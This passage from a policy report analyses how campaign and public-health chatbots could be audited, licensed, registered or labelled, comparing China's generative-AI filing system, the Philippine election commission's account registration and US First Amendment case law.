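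The auditor should also look for differences between groups of voters. Giving car owners and everyone else different arguments is ordinary campaigning if the arguments are true. It would be more worrying if the chatbot made more false claims to older people, or if the same arguments changed their views much more than other people's. Article 9 requires makers to consider whether their systems are likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but it does not require this comparison.

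Finally, the auditor checks whether the instructions the committee disclosed are the ones the chatbot uses. This requires access to the whole running system, not just a copy of the instructions. Test conversations from ordinary phone numbers can then show whether voters get the same chatbot as the auditor. If a hidden instruction affected one conversation in 20, the auditor would need 59 test conversations for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. If it affected one in 100, the auditor would need 299. The auditor would also have to recognise the instruction's effect, which is much easier with a false claim than with a slight change of emphasis.

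### Who pays and who sees the results

If each participant costs €5 in fees and recruitment, the basic test of 2,180 people would cost about €10,900, plus the auditor's time. That is about 2% of the budget of a Yes committee with €500,000, but more than half the budget of a residents' group with €20,000. Requiring this test of every campaign would therefore favour rich ones. It would be fairer to require it only of campaigns that contact many voters, and to let smaller ones use a cheaper check of their claims and instructions.

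The texting company could pay for one test and spread the cost over many clients, but the result would apply only to the instructions tested. The company would also choose and pay its own auditor, and auditors who depend on repeat business have a reason to be lenient. The large platforms' audits have the same weakness. An election authority could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor and billing the campaign.

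The authority should see the full results, including the conversations with test participants. Voters need only a short public summary before polling day, with the size of the effect, the share of accurate claims and any important omissions. If the size of the effect is published, the company could use a high figure to advertise its chatbot to other campaigns. But if it is kept secret, only the company and its clients will know how well the chatbot worked.

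### When the instructions change overnight

A campaign can rewrite its chatbot's instructions in a minute. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which broadly means a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A company selling a chatbot that can argue for any position can say it planned for new instructions from the start. The toll committee could then pass a test one day and tell the chatbot the next day to deny that commuters would pay more, with no duty to have it reassessed.

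The chatbot can also change even if the committee changes nothing. One update to GPT-4o raised its persuasive effect by more than the 3 points this audit is designed to detect. If the texting company switches models mid-campaign, the audit's result may no longer apply.

Repeating the full test after every edit would be too slow and expensive. A better rule would require the company to keep a dated copy of every version and run a few hundred automated conversations after each change. If the share of false claims rose, or the chatbot stopped answering questions about commuters' costs, the company would have to withdraw the change until an auditor had reviewed it.

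The company could also send the election authority a digital fingerprint of each version, which is a short code calculated from the instructions. The code changes if anyone alters a word. The authority would not learn the campaign's strategy, but it could later confirm that the copies were genuine. It would still have to send some test messages of its own, because a dishonest company could submit the fingerprint of one version and run another.

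Requiring the authority to approve each change would offer more protection, but that would amount to a licence. It would also slow corrections. If the city lowered the proposed toll a week before the vote, the chatbot would have to keep quoting the old toll until the authority approved the update.

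## China's filing system and the case for requiring a licence

Unlike the EU, which lets the maker of a campaign chatbot judge its own product before launch, China leaves that judgment to the state. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first let the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, question the chatbot, and the regulator can keep it offline until its answers are acceptable. China's filing system restrains political speech far more than deception, so it is a poor model for elections, but it shows what a licence involves in practice.

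### Three procedures

China's main rules are the Interim Measures of July 2023, which apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translation in AGORA). An earlier draft required a security assessment before any such service opened. The final version limits this requirement to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, found from interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 that this phrase covers practically every chatbot open to the public, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses.

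Article 17 of the measures requires these services to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The filing duty comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts people see. Those rules let a company launch first and file within ten working days. For generative AI, regulators added a second, much harder filing that the measures do not describe. One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still describe a "dual filing" requirement. Companies that connect their product to a model someone else has filed can now use a lighter procedure.

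| Procedure | Who goes through it | What the authority receives | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people | A description of the algorithm and its training data, and a self-assessment | 2 to 5 months or more |
| Generative AI filing | Companies that build or retrain a model | A self-assessment, blocked keywords, test questions and access to the model | 3 to 6 months |
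| Local registration | Companies that connect to a filed model | Shorter documents that rely on the model's own filing | 2 to 3 months |

The times are estimates from Tech Jack Solutions, not legal deadlines. If the health agency were Chinese and ran its vaccination chatbot on a filed model, it would need only the local registration. Even so, if it applied in September, it might not have its chatbot until December, well into the flu season. If the agency retrained the model on its own material, it would need the full filing. Many organisations retrain models in this way. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* counted 201 registered models in the city, of which 109 were retrained versions of models already on the register.

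### The tests

A company starts with the algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. For the generative AI filing, it submits a safety report on its own model, its user agreement, its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts for the provincial regulator, whose officials or contractors then question the model. If they dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and they test it again. Bit Wise found no official account of the questions testers ask, but everyone interviewed expected content to be the main concern.

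The company's own tests follow a published standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard requires at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, another 500 that the model should refuse to answer, and 500 that it should not refuse. The model passes if at least 90% of the sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks.

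The model must also refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions, so it can answer 25 of the 500 and still pass. It may refuse no more than 5% of the permitted ones, which stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

Companies may have to prepare far more than the minimum. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

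Agencies now coach companies for the test, according to Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which also draws on the Journal. Coaching weakens any licence that depends on an exam, because a model prepared for the exam questions may behave differently when the public asks other questions.

### Is the filing a licence?

Scholars have disagreed about whether China's filing system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies merely had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators treated registration "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan on the generative AI filing, where companies have to wait for approval and may have to change their product. Zhang's description fits the local registration of apps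 better.

Companies don't formally fail the filing process; they adjust their models and apply again. The regulator publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many applicants gave up. By May 2024, about 45% of China's 305 known models had been filed successfully. This figure is not a pass rate, because academic institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have meant to release them.

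The list has grown quickly since. It had 190 models in August 2024 and 748 services at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Later figures in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) and *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) bring the total to 868 filed services and 530 registered apps by the end of April 2026. A licence need not stop companies from launching chatbots in large numbers, and in China it mainly determines what those chatbots will discuss.

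### Deception and political speech

China's rules against deception are mostly separate from its filing system. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to put a visible or audible label on AI-made content and a hidden one in the file's data. For a chatbot, a notice beside the conversation is enough. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell users when they find it. A user may ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. A Beijing notice carried by Webull (2025) reminded operators of registered apps to add the labels and to display the name and filing number of the model they use.

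Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reported that the regulator was acting against people who use AI to impersonate others and was planning rules on chatbots that behave like humans. The December 2025 draft of those rules would require providers to remind users that they are talking to an AI, and would ban providers from using misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. This ban is close to the EU's ban on manipulation, but it does not require significant harm.

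CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* notes that regulators in many countries would recognise several of the risks the filing covers, such as biased answers, leaks of personal information and copyright breaches. Other items concern how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system and history. Chinese chatbots can't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square uprising or question President Xi Jinping's policies, and must end the conversation if a user keeps asking such questions. The Interim Measures also require their output to reflect "core socialist values". The licence therefore silences criticism and also makes every approved chatbot a possible channel for the government's views.

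None of the published tests measures how much a chatbot changes people's opinions or checks whether it hides who is paying for it. Suppose a Chinese city planned a road toll and some residents built a chatbot to argue against it. Even if every claim were true and the chatbot displayed an AI label and the residents' names at the top, the regulator could withhold approval because it criticised official policy. The regulator could also approve a chatbot from the city that never mentioned what commuters would pay.

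### Registering accounts in the Philippines

The Philippine election commission, Comelec, used a lighter system for the May 2025 elections. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Internet Technology* (2024) required candidates and parties to register their official accounts, websites, podcasts and other online platforms. Applicants had to swear before a notary that they would not use AI for disinformation or take foreign money for the online campaign.

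Comelec calls this registration, but its commissioners approve or deny each application, and it can ask platforms to remove unregistered accounts. On paper, that is a licence for the account, but it doesn't cover the AI system, and Comelec doesn't check messages in advance.

The guidelines also require a content label on any campaign material made with AI. The label must explain how the campaign used AI and confirm that everyone depicted agreed to it. On a poster, it must be at least as large as the largest lettering. A video needs both a written and a spoken notice, at the beginning and the end.

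Only 31% of the 43,033 people who had filed for office had registered their social media accounts by the December 2024 deadline (Cabalza, 2024, *Only 31% of bets in 2025 polls register social media accounts*). Two months later, 29 of the 66 Senate candidates and 85 of the 155 party lists had complied (Aning, 2025, *Comelec eyes shutdown of unregistered socmed campaigners*). Others had submitted documents that were late, not notarised or inconsistent. Comelec told those who had not complied to take their pages down, or it would ask the platforms to do so.

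The original rules also covered private individuals whose pages mainly promoted or attacked a candidate. After critics objected that this threatened free speech and privacy, Comelec dropped the penalties for these individuals, and so gave up most of its control over paid influencers.

The EU Election Observation Mission's *Philippines 2025 Final Report* (2025) concluded that disinformation had only a limited effect on the online campaign, and gave Comelec some of the credit. Comelec sent Meta 1,326 removal requests, and Meta approved 94% of them within 24 hours. But Meta had also improved its own detection, and the observers did not separate the effect of registration from that of the requests. They also found that some candidates had inflated their follower counts by more than a million, which was legal.

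The Philippine labelling rule was hard to follow exactly. Fact-checkers at Tsek.ph examined an AI-generated video promoting a party list, Ang Probinsyano, that broke the rule even though Facebook's AI label gave viewers some notice. Outright fakes also circulated, including a statement about the arrest of former president Rodrigo Duterte falsely attributed to the basketball player LeBron James, according to VERA Files' *AI fakery rises but cheapfakes still rule the race*.

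The clearest case of covert AI persuasion came to light through a provider. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes how the company banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Comm&Sense, a Philippine marketing firm. Beltran reported in *Pro-Marcos Jnr, Philippines-originated ChatGPT accounts banned over AI misuse* that the firm had used the accounts to write large numbers of short political comments for TikTok and Facebook, many praising President Marcos. A register of official accounts is little use against people who pretend to be ordinary citizens.

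Comelec has kept the system. It also ordered candidates in the September 2026 election in the Bangsamoro region to register their online campaign platforms, according to Murcia's *Comelec orders BARMM bets to register official online campaign platforms* (2026). Arizona State University's *Country Profile* (2026) reports that election authorities in the Maldives and Bangladesh have consulted Comelec on their own rules.

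### The argument for a licence

Supporters of licences can argue that a vote is hard to reverse. If the toll committee's chatbot lied to thousands of people, an authority could fine the committee a year later, but the toll gates would already be built. A dishonest campaign can also wait until the last few days before the vote to lie, when a complaint would come too late.

Under a licence requirement, officials examine a system before it launches. The applicant has to show the instructions it gave the system and let officials test it running, so the authority needn't reconstruct a hidden campaign from a few screenshots. The applicant also bears the burden of proof, so it can't launch a chatbot for commuters unless it can explain what the chatbot tells them.

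The authority can also stop a campaign at once by withdrawing its licence, whereas a large donor might simply pay a fine. A system like China's filing numbers could make this cheap to enforce. If every campaign chatbot had to show a number, a phone company could check it against a public list and block texts from any sender without a listed number. But withdrawal can't undo conversations that have already taken place, and somebody still has to notice the breach.

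The strength of these arguments depends on the size of the danger. Even the generous estimate for the toll referendum was 800 votes, and honest arguments might win most of those. That could justify a check before a close vote, but it is a weaker reason to make every campaign in the country ask for permission.

### The argument against

The most serious objection is that the government of the day, or officials it appoints, would decide who may persuade voters. China is the extreme case, but an elected government can misuse this power too, especially if the law's criteria are vague. Comelec may reject "nuisance" candidates who it thinks make a mockery of the election, and it turned down 118 of 184 applications to run for the Senate in 2025. The EU observers criticised these criteria as subjective and especially hard on newcomers. They also reported that Comelec filed a criminal libel complaint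 against a local candidate who had publicly worried about hacked counting machines. It would be hard to trust a body that treats critics this way to judge whether their chatbots were misleading.

An election watchdog quoted in VERA Files' *Comelec urged to regulate AI and deepfakes, not content* preferred requiring disclosure of AI use, arguing that content controls lead to censorship.

Licences also favour organisations with lawyers and time. Most Philippine candidates didn't manage to register an account by the deadline, so a residents' group would struggle with 2,000 test questions. But the advantage seems to go to whoever is best organised, which isn't always those in power. Of the 29 Senate candidates who complied, ten came from Makabayan, a left-wing opposition bloc, and only one came from President Marcos's own party.

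Delay is a problem for everyone. Convos needed under three weeks for its Wisconsin texts, while China's fastest procedure takes at least two months.

Finally, anyone can download an open model and run it without permission from its maker or the state. Even small models can be trained to persuade well, so a campaign that expected to be refused a licence could use one of these instead. The licence requirement would then delay only honest campaigns.

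### Licensing the model, the campaign or the firm

A government could license the model, each campaign or the firm that runs campaigns for others, and these objections don't apply equally to all three.

| What needs a licence | Official control over messages | Burden on small groups | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Large if the test covers political answers | None, if they use a licensed model | Largely escape |
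| Each campaign | Very large | Heavy | Covered in law, but hard to detect |
| The campaign firm | Small, if the criteria are objective | Light for its clients | Covered when a firm uses one |

A licence for the model would suit small groups best, since the Yes committee and a poor residents' group could both use any approved model without applying for anything. It would also mean far fewer applications. But a check on the model alone would miss the instructions that a campaign adds later. It would also let the authority influence every campaign at once. If approved models had to refuse to criticise the toll, only the No side would lose its chatbot. A law could limit this danger by confining the test to matters such as whether the model admits to being an AI.

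Only a licence for each campaign would let officials read the toll committee's instruction about the outer districts before any voter got a text. The objections to licensing are also strongest for this version. The city council proposed the toll, and an office answerable to the council might decide whether the No campaign's arguments were fair. In the United States, such a permit would also face constitutional limits.

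Licensing would also need many officials. Comelec's chairman said the commission lacked the staff to monitor the content of campaign materials, according to ABS-CBN News' *Comelec seeks to regulate AI, combat deepfakes in 2025 polls*. If one in ten of the 43,033 people who filed for office had used a chatbot, and each review took one official a day, Comelec would have needed about 215 reviewers to finish within 20 working days. Any later change to a chatbot's instructions would have added more reviews.

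Licensing the firm avoids most of these problems. The authority could check who owns the texting company, whether it labels its chatbots and whether it keeps copies of their instructions, without judging any client's arguments. The company could apply long before an election, so its clients would not have to wait. The company would need the licence whichever model it used, including an open one.

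Volunteers who run their own chatbot would fall outside this system unless the law covered them separately. The law could require a licence from anyone who contacts more than, say, 10,000 voters. This would cover the Yes committee if it built its own system, but not most residents' groups. Anonymous operators would ignore the rule, but phone companies could at least block texts sent without a valid number.

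The government could still refuse licences to firms that work for the opposition. Objective criteria, a short deadline for decisions and a quick appeal to a court would make this harder, though not impossible. Withdrawing a firm's licence because one client's chatbot made false claims a week before polling day would also silence all its other clients, so the authority would need the power to suspend a single chatbot.

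Given that power, plain registration might work nearly as well as a licence. A registered firm could start work at once, and the authority could suspend it for lying or for hiding its records. A licence has a clear advantage only for a firm's first campaign. A company set up for a single referendum could register, mislead voters for three weeks and dissolve itself before anyone finished investigating.

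## Labels, registration and permits in American courts

In the United States, any rule for campaign chatbots must comply with the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. The form of the rule determines which test judges apply, and so how much the government has to prove. The Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down laws that made people get a permit before arguing for a cause, but in 2010 it upheld, by eight votes to one, a requirement that campaign advertisements state who was responsible for them.

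| Test | What the government must show | Where judges usually apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it | Rules that depend on topic or message, and most compelled statements outside commerce |
| Exacting scrutiny | An important interest, and a rule that closely fits it | Disclosure of who pays for a campaign |
| The *Zauderer* test | A reasonable link to preventing deception, and no undue burden | Factual notices in commercial advertising |

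### Permits

Judges are most hostile to permits, which silence people before anyone has shown that they did something wrong. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), R. J. Thomas, a union president, did not have the organiser's card that Texas required when he urged oil workers near Houston to join a union. Texas courts sentenced him to three days in jail and a $100 fine. The state argued that its officials could not refuse anyone a card, so the rule merely identified speakers. The Supreme Court overturned the sentence by five votes to four, holding that a state can't make people register before they speak in public for a lawful cause. It added that a state could require registration from someone who collects money or subscriptions.

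North Carolina required professional fundraisers to wait for a licence, while volunteers could start as soon as they applied. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court assumed that a state may license professional fundraisers, but it struck down this requirement. The law set no deadline for a decision, so officials could silence a fundraiser by not acting on the application.

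In *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002), Jehovah's Witnesses challenged a permit rule in Stratton, an Ohio village of 278 people. Anyone who wanted to go door to door for a cause first had to fill in a form at the mayor's office. The permit was free and routinely issued, but the Supreme Court ruled against the village by eight votes to one, calling such a rule offensive to "the very notion of a free society". The justices agreed that preventing fraud and protecting residents' privacy were important aims, but the rule also covered religious and political canvassers who asked for no money. It ended their anonymity and prevented spontaneous canvassing.

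A permit for each campaign chatbot would be much harder to defend than Stratton's permit, because an official would read the arguments before deciding. A licence for the texting company would be easier to defend. The state could rely on *Riley* if it used objective criteria, decided within days and allowed a quick appeal to a court. But *Riley* concerned professional fundraisers, whom a state has an obvious reason to check because they handle donors' money. The toll committee's texting company only sends arguments, so a court might well treat it like the canvassers in Stratton.

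Rules on how campaigns contact people are safer in court if they apply regardless of the message. Federal law bans most automated calls to mobile phones without consent, including political calls. When political consultants challenged the ban in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down an exemption for calls to collect government debts and left the rest of the law in force.

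### Compelled labels

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention the costs, because this was "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about his own services.

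*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows the limits of that test. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or cheap state services that included abortion. The Court found that the notice was controversial and was not about the clinics' own services, and it refused to create a weaker standard for professional speech. Unlicensed centres had to state in their advertisements that they had no medical licence. This second notice was plainly factual, but it took 29 words, in as many as 13 languages, and California had not shown that it would solve a real problem. The Court ruled against both notices, five to four.

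The toll chatbot sells nothing, so *Riley* is a closer guide than *Zauderer*. North Carolina also made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past collections had reached the charities. The Court applied strict scrutiny and struck this down, noting that the state could publish the figures itself. In a footnote, however, it accepted that a state could make fundraisers disclose that they were professionals. An AI-identity label resembles that disclosure because it is a short fact about who or what is speaking. The footnote was not needed to decide the case, so it doesn't bind later courts.

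Intent disclosure is more like the rule that failed, because it makes a speaker begin with information likely to put the listener off. In the British experiment, this disclosure halved a chatbot's effect. In court, a state could cite that result to show that voters lacked important information, and a campaign could cite it to show how heavily the rule burdened its speech.

Sponsor disclosure has stronger support. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which let companies and unions spend freely on elections, also upheld the requirement that broadcast election advertisements identify who is responsible for them. The Court reasoned that voters need this information to judge what they hear.

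In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), partly because an author may have good reasons to stay anonymous and a referendum has no candidate to corrupt. A resident who runs a small chatbot at her own expense would have a similar claim, but the Yes committee, with a company behind it and 200,000 people to text, would not. In 2023 a federal appeals court declined to block a San Francisco rule that makes ballot-measure committees name their largest donors in their advertisements. Such a rule would reveal the toll-gate company's support for the Yes committee.

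Who has to disclose also matters. In 2018 Maryland required large websites, including those of newspapers, to publish details about the buyers of political ads and keep records for state inspectors. Google stopped selling political ads in the state. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled for the newspapers because the law forced publishers to speak and gave them a reason to refuse political ads. Requiring the toll committee to disclose would be legally safer than requiring it of every company that carries the committee's messages.

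### California's label and the joke

The main test of AI labels began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign ad that used an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that such videos should be illegal. He signed AB 2839 in September, and Kohls sued the same day.

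AB 2839 covered digitally made or altered content that looked authentic and was likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. It applied from 120 days before an election and, in some cases, until 60 days after. Anyone who received the material could sue for damages. Satire was lawful only with a label that stayed on screen throughout the video. The label's letters had to be at least as large as any other text, so it would have filled the whole frame of Kohls's video.

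In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of the law that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He thought a narrower label requirement might be constitutional, and he left in force a rule requiring audio recordings to carry a spoken notice at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he struck down the whole law, including the audio rule, reasoning that the parts he might have saved would do too little for the state's purpose.

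Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling interest. He ruled against AB 2839 because it punished deepfakes that hurt candidates but not those that helped them, and because almost anyone could sue. California could have banned only false claims about when, where or how to vote, or let only injured candidates sue. The Supreme Court had written in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may forbid messages intended to mislead people about voting procedures.

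California argued that the law didn't cover satire because nobody believes satire is real. But it had earlier told the judge that a voter might believe Kohls's video, and a good imitation of a voice is meant to convince. Satire was therefore exempt only if it carried a label, and "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". On the label's size, Mendez cited an earlier appeals court ruling that a warning covering 20% of a soft-drink advertisement was too large.

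He also thought California could rely on fact-checkers and crowdsourced corrections. That argument is reasonable for a public video with millions of viewers, but much weaker for the toll chatbot, because opponents and fact-checkers cannot see its conversations. A state defending a disclosure rule for chatbots should make this difference central to its case.

Mendez separately struck down AB 2655, which would have made platforms remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). California appealed in September 2025. *Kohls v. Bonta*, from the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, lists the plaintiffs' March 2026 brief as the latest filing. The brief argues that AB 2655 is overridden by Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

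The first injunction did not affect a simpler California rule that required candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their own ads, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down Hawaii's law in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* on 30 January 2026, three days before it was due to apply to that year's elections. The law required a label as large as California's and, for edited material, a reference to the original. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour. Dawn O'Brien, one of the plaintiffs, wanted to post an AI image of President Trump endorsing the Democratic governor, and refused to label it. The state maintained that the law did not cover her posts, but never promised not to prosecute her. The judge found this enough to let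 her sue before posting anything.

Hawaii's experts persuaded the judge that deepfakes can confuse voters. But the state could not show that less restrictive measures, such as public corrections or teaching people to recognise fakes, would fail, and nothing indicated that legislators had considered them. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* attributes the California and Hawaii defeats to the lack of an exemption for satire. The courts' reasons were broader, so adding an exemption would not necessarily save a similar law.

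Montana requires a label on AI ads that depict a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or deceive voters, if the ads run within 60 days of an election, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Three complaints concerned mailers from a committee linked to Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator. In August the state regulator accepted that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026).

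The judge still blocked enforcement against Bartel and his committee in September. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the judge thought the earlier complaints gave them good reason to fear more. The order protects only them, and it is a preliminary finding that the law is probably unconstitutional.

Minnesota's outright ban has lasted longer, though no court has upheld it on the merits. In February 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend it because a legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that, in a separate case brought by Musk's company X, the judge rejected X's Section 230 claim because X had not shown that it ever spread deepfakes to influence an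 election. The state has since asked the court to dismiss X's revised challenge, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

The same appeals court, however, has suspended a Minnesota law that bars toolmakers from letting users create fake nude images of identifiable people. The order, issued on 2 October 2026, applies while Musk's xAI challenges the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). It doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. But if a state may not enforce even this ban during a lawsuit, a law requiring model providers to block political persuasion would be hard to defend.

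In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly or recklessly false statements about ballot questions, so the toll committee's false claims would be protected there too.

### Registering foreign agents

Federal law already requires registration for some kinds of persuasion. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, anyone who does political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign client must generally register with the Justice Department within ten days of agreeing to the work. The agent files the contract, reports regularly on income and activities, and labels the material it distributes with the client's name, but doesn't need the department's approval for the message.

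*Meese v. Keene* (1987) concerned three Canadian films, two about acid rain and one about nuclear war. The Foreign Agents Registration Act classed them as "political propaganda". Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show the films but feared that the term would damage his reputation. The Supreme Court ruled against him 5–3, reasoning that the act gave the public more information and left Keene free to show the films and explain why he disagreed with the term. Congress replaced "political propaganda" with "informational materials" in 1995.

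In September 2025 Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, filed a $6 million contract in the register for a new kind of campaign on Israel's behalf. Besides producing social media posts for young Americans, the firm was to create websites and other content meant to influence how ChatGPT and similar chatbots framed their answers. The websites would need the act's label, but a chatbot can repeat a page's argument without the label, so a user who asked about Israel could hardly have learned of the campaign from the reply. The filing does not show whether the work changed any answers.

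No equivalent federal register covers a domestic client like the toll-gate company. A state could create one, but *Thomas v. Collins* makes it risky to require registration before a campaign starts, so a duty to file within a few days of starting would be safer. The state should also limit what it collects. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down California's requirement that charities disclose their major donors to the state, because the state gathered thousands of lists that it hardly used. A register of every chatbot's full instructions could fail for the same reason. The register would reveal much less if it held digital fingerprints of the instructions, with the originals available if someone complains.

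### Targeting limits and audits

A limit on personal data regulates speech if it singles out persuasion. Vermont barred drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions in their marketing unless the doctors consented, but let researchers and others use the same records. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). A rule that kept only political campaigns from buying the car-ownership file would have the same defect. A general privacy law that also covered shops and insurers would be easier to defend.

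Audits carry a similar danger if they require companies to write opinions about speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online services assess the risk of children seeing harmful content and plan how to reduce it. An audit that only checks whether a chatbot discloses that it is an AI requires much less of companies.

### Whose speech is a chatbot's reply?

All these cases assume that somebody is speaking. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, although she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, leaving the question undecided.

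The toll committee has a stronger claim than a companion chatbot's maker because it chose the cause, wrote the instructions and sent the first message. In *Kohls*, the videos did not lose their protection because they were made with AI. But Kohls could watch his video before posting it, while nobody at the committee reads the chatbot's replies before voters do. If the chatbot invents a cost for the toll, the committee did not decide to say that. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned whether a platform's choices remain its own expression when it leaves them to an AI.

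The provider's claim is even weaker if it sells the same model to both sides, but voters would still have their own right to receive information. A permit law would therefore remain open to constitutional challenge even if a court decided that machine-written replies were not the committee's speech. It would still restrict political campaigns because of their subject and deprive voters of answers they had asked for.

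### Which rules would survive

| Rule | Prospects | Closest decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor disclosure by well-funded campaigns | Good | *Citizens United* |
| Ban on lies about when or how to vote | Good | *Mansky* |
| Short AI-identity label | Fairly good | *Riley* |
| Registration of paid firms soon after they start | Fairly good | *Meese* |
| Licence for campaign firms | Doubtful | *Riley* |
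| Intent disclosure | Doubtful | *Riley* |
| Targeting limit for political campaigns only | Poor | *Sorrell* |
| Large label on deepfakes, including satire | Poor | *Kohls* |
| Ban on false claims about a ballot question | Poor | *281 Care* |
| Permit for each campaign | Very poor | *Watchtower* |

Some lawyers would consider even the AI-identity label vulnerable to legal challenge. Judge Mendez rejected the comparison between AI labels and sponsor disclosure, and courts in his circuit apply strict scrutiny to most compelled noncommercial speech. A challenger could also cite the experiments in which telling people they were dealing with AI did not make it less persuasive. The state would do better to defend the label on the basis of voters' interest in knowing that they are talking to a machine.

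The table may underestimate what the courts will allow. The deepfake rulings come from trial judges, whose decisions don't bind other courts, and they mostly concern satirists. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these laws. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages, and applied a more lenient test than strict scrutiny. A state could argue that software texting 200,000 people is nothing like a Jehovah's Witness at a neighbour's door. That argument might persuade a court to uphold a licence for large texting firms that is issued quickly and on objective criteria, but it is much less likely to save a permit that depends on an official's opinion of the arguments for a toll.

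## Public health campaigns, from text reminders to vaccination chatbots

The First Amendment restricts how American governments treat other people's speech, but it hardly restricts what they say themselves. A health agency can urge people to get vaccinated without permission from a court or regulator. If any persuader deserves lighter rules, a health agency does, since most of the people it contacts want to stay healthy. There is a fairly good case for letting an agency use medical records to decide whom to contact, but a poor one for letting it exaggerate or hide its purpose, and the evidence suggests it would gain little by doing either.

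### Text reminders

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options or significantly changing their cost. Reminders are nudges, and so are defaults, such as a pre-ticked box on a form. The largest tests of vaccination nudges took place in the United States in autumn 2020, when researchers wanted to learn what might work for the coming Covid vaccines.

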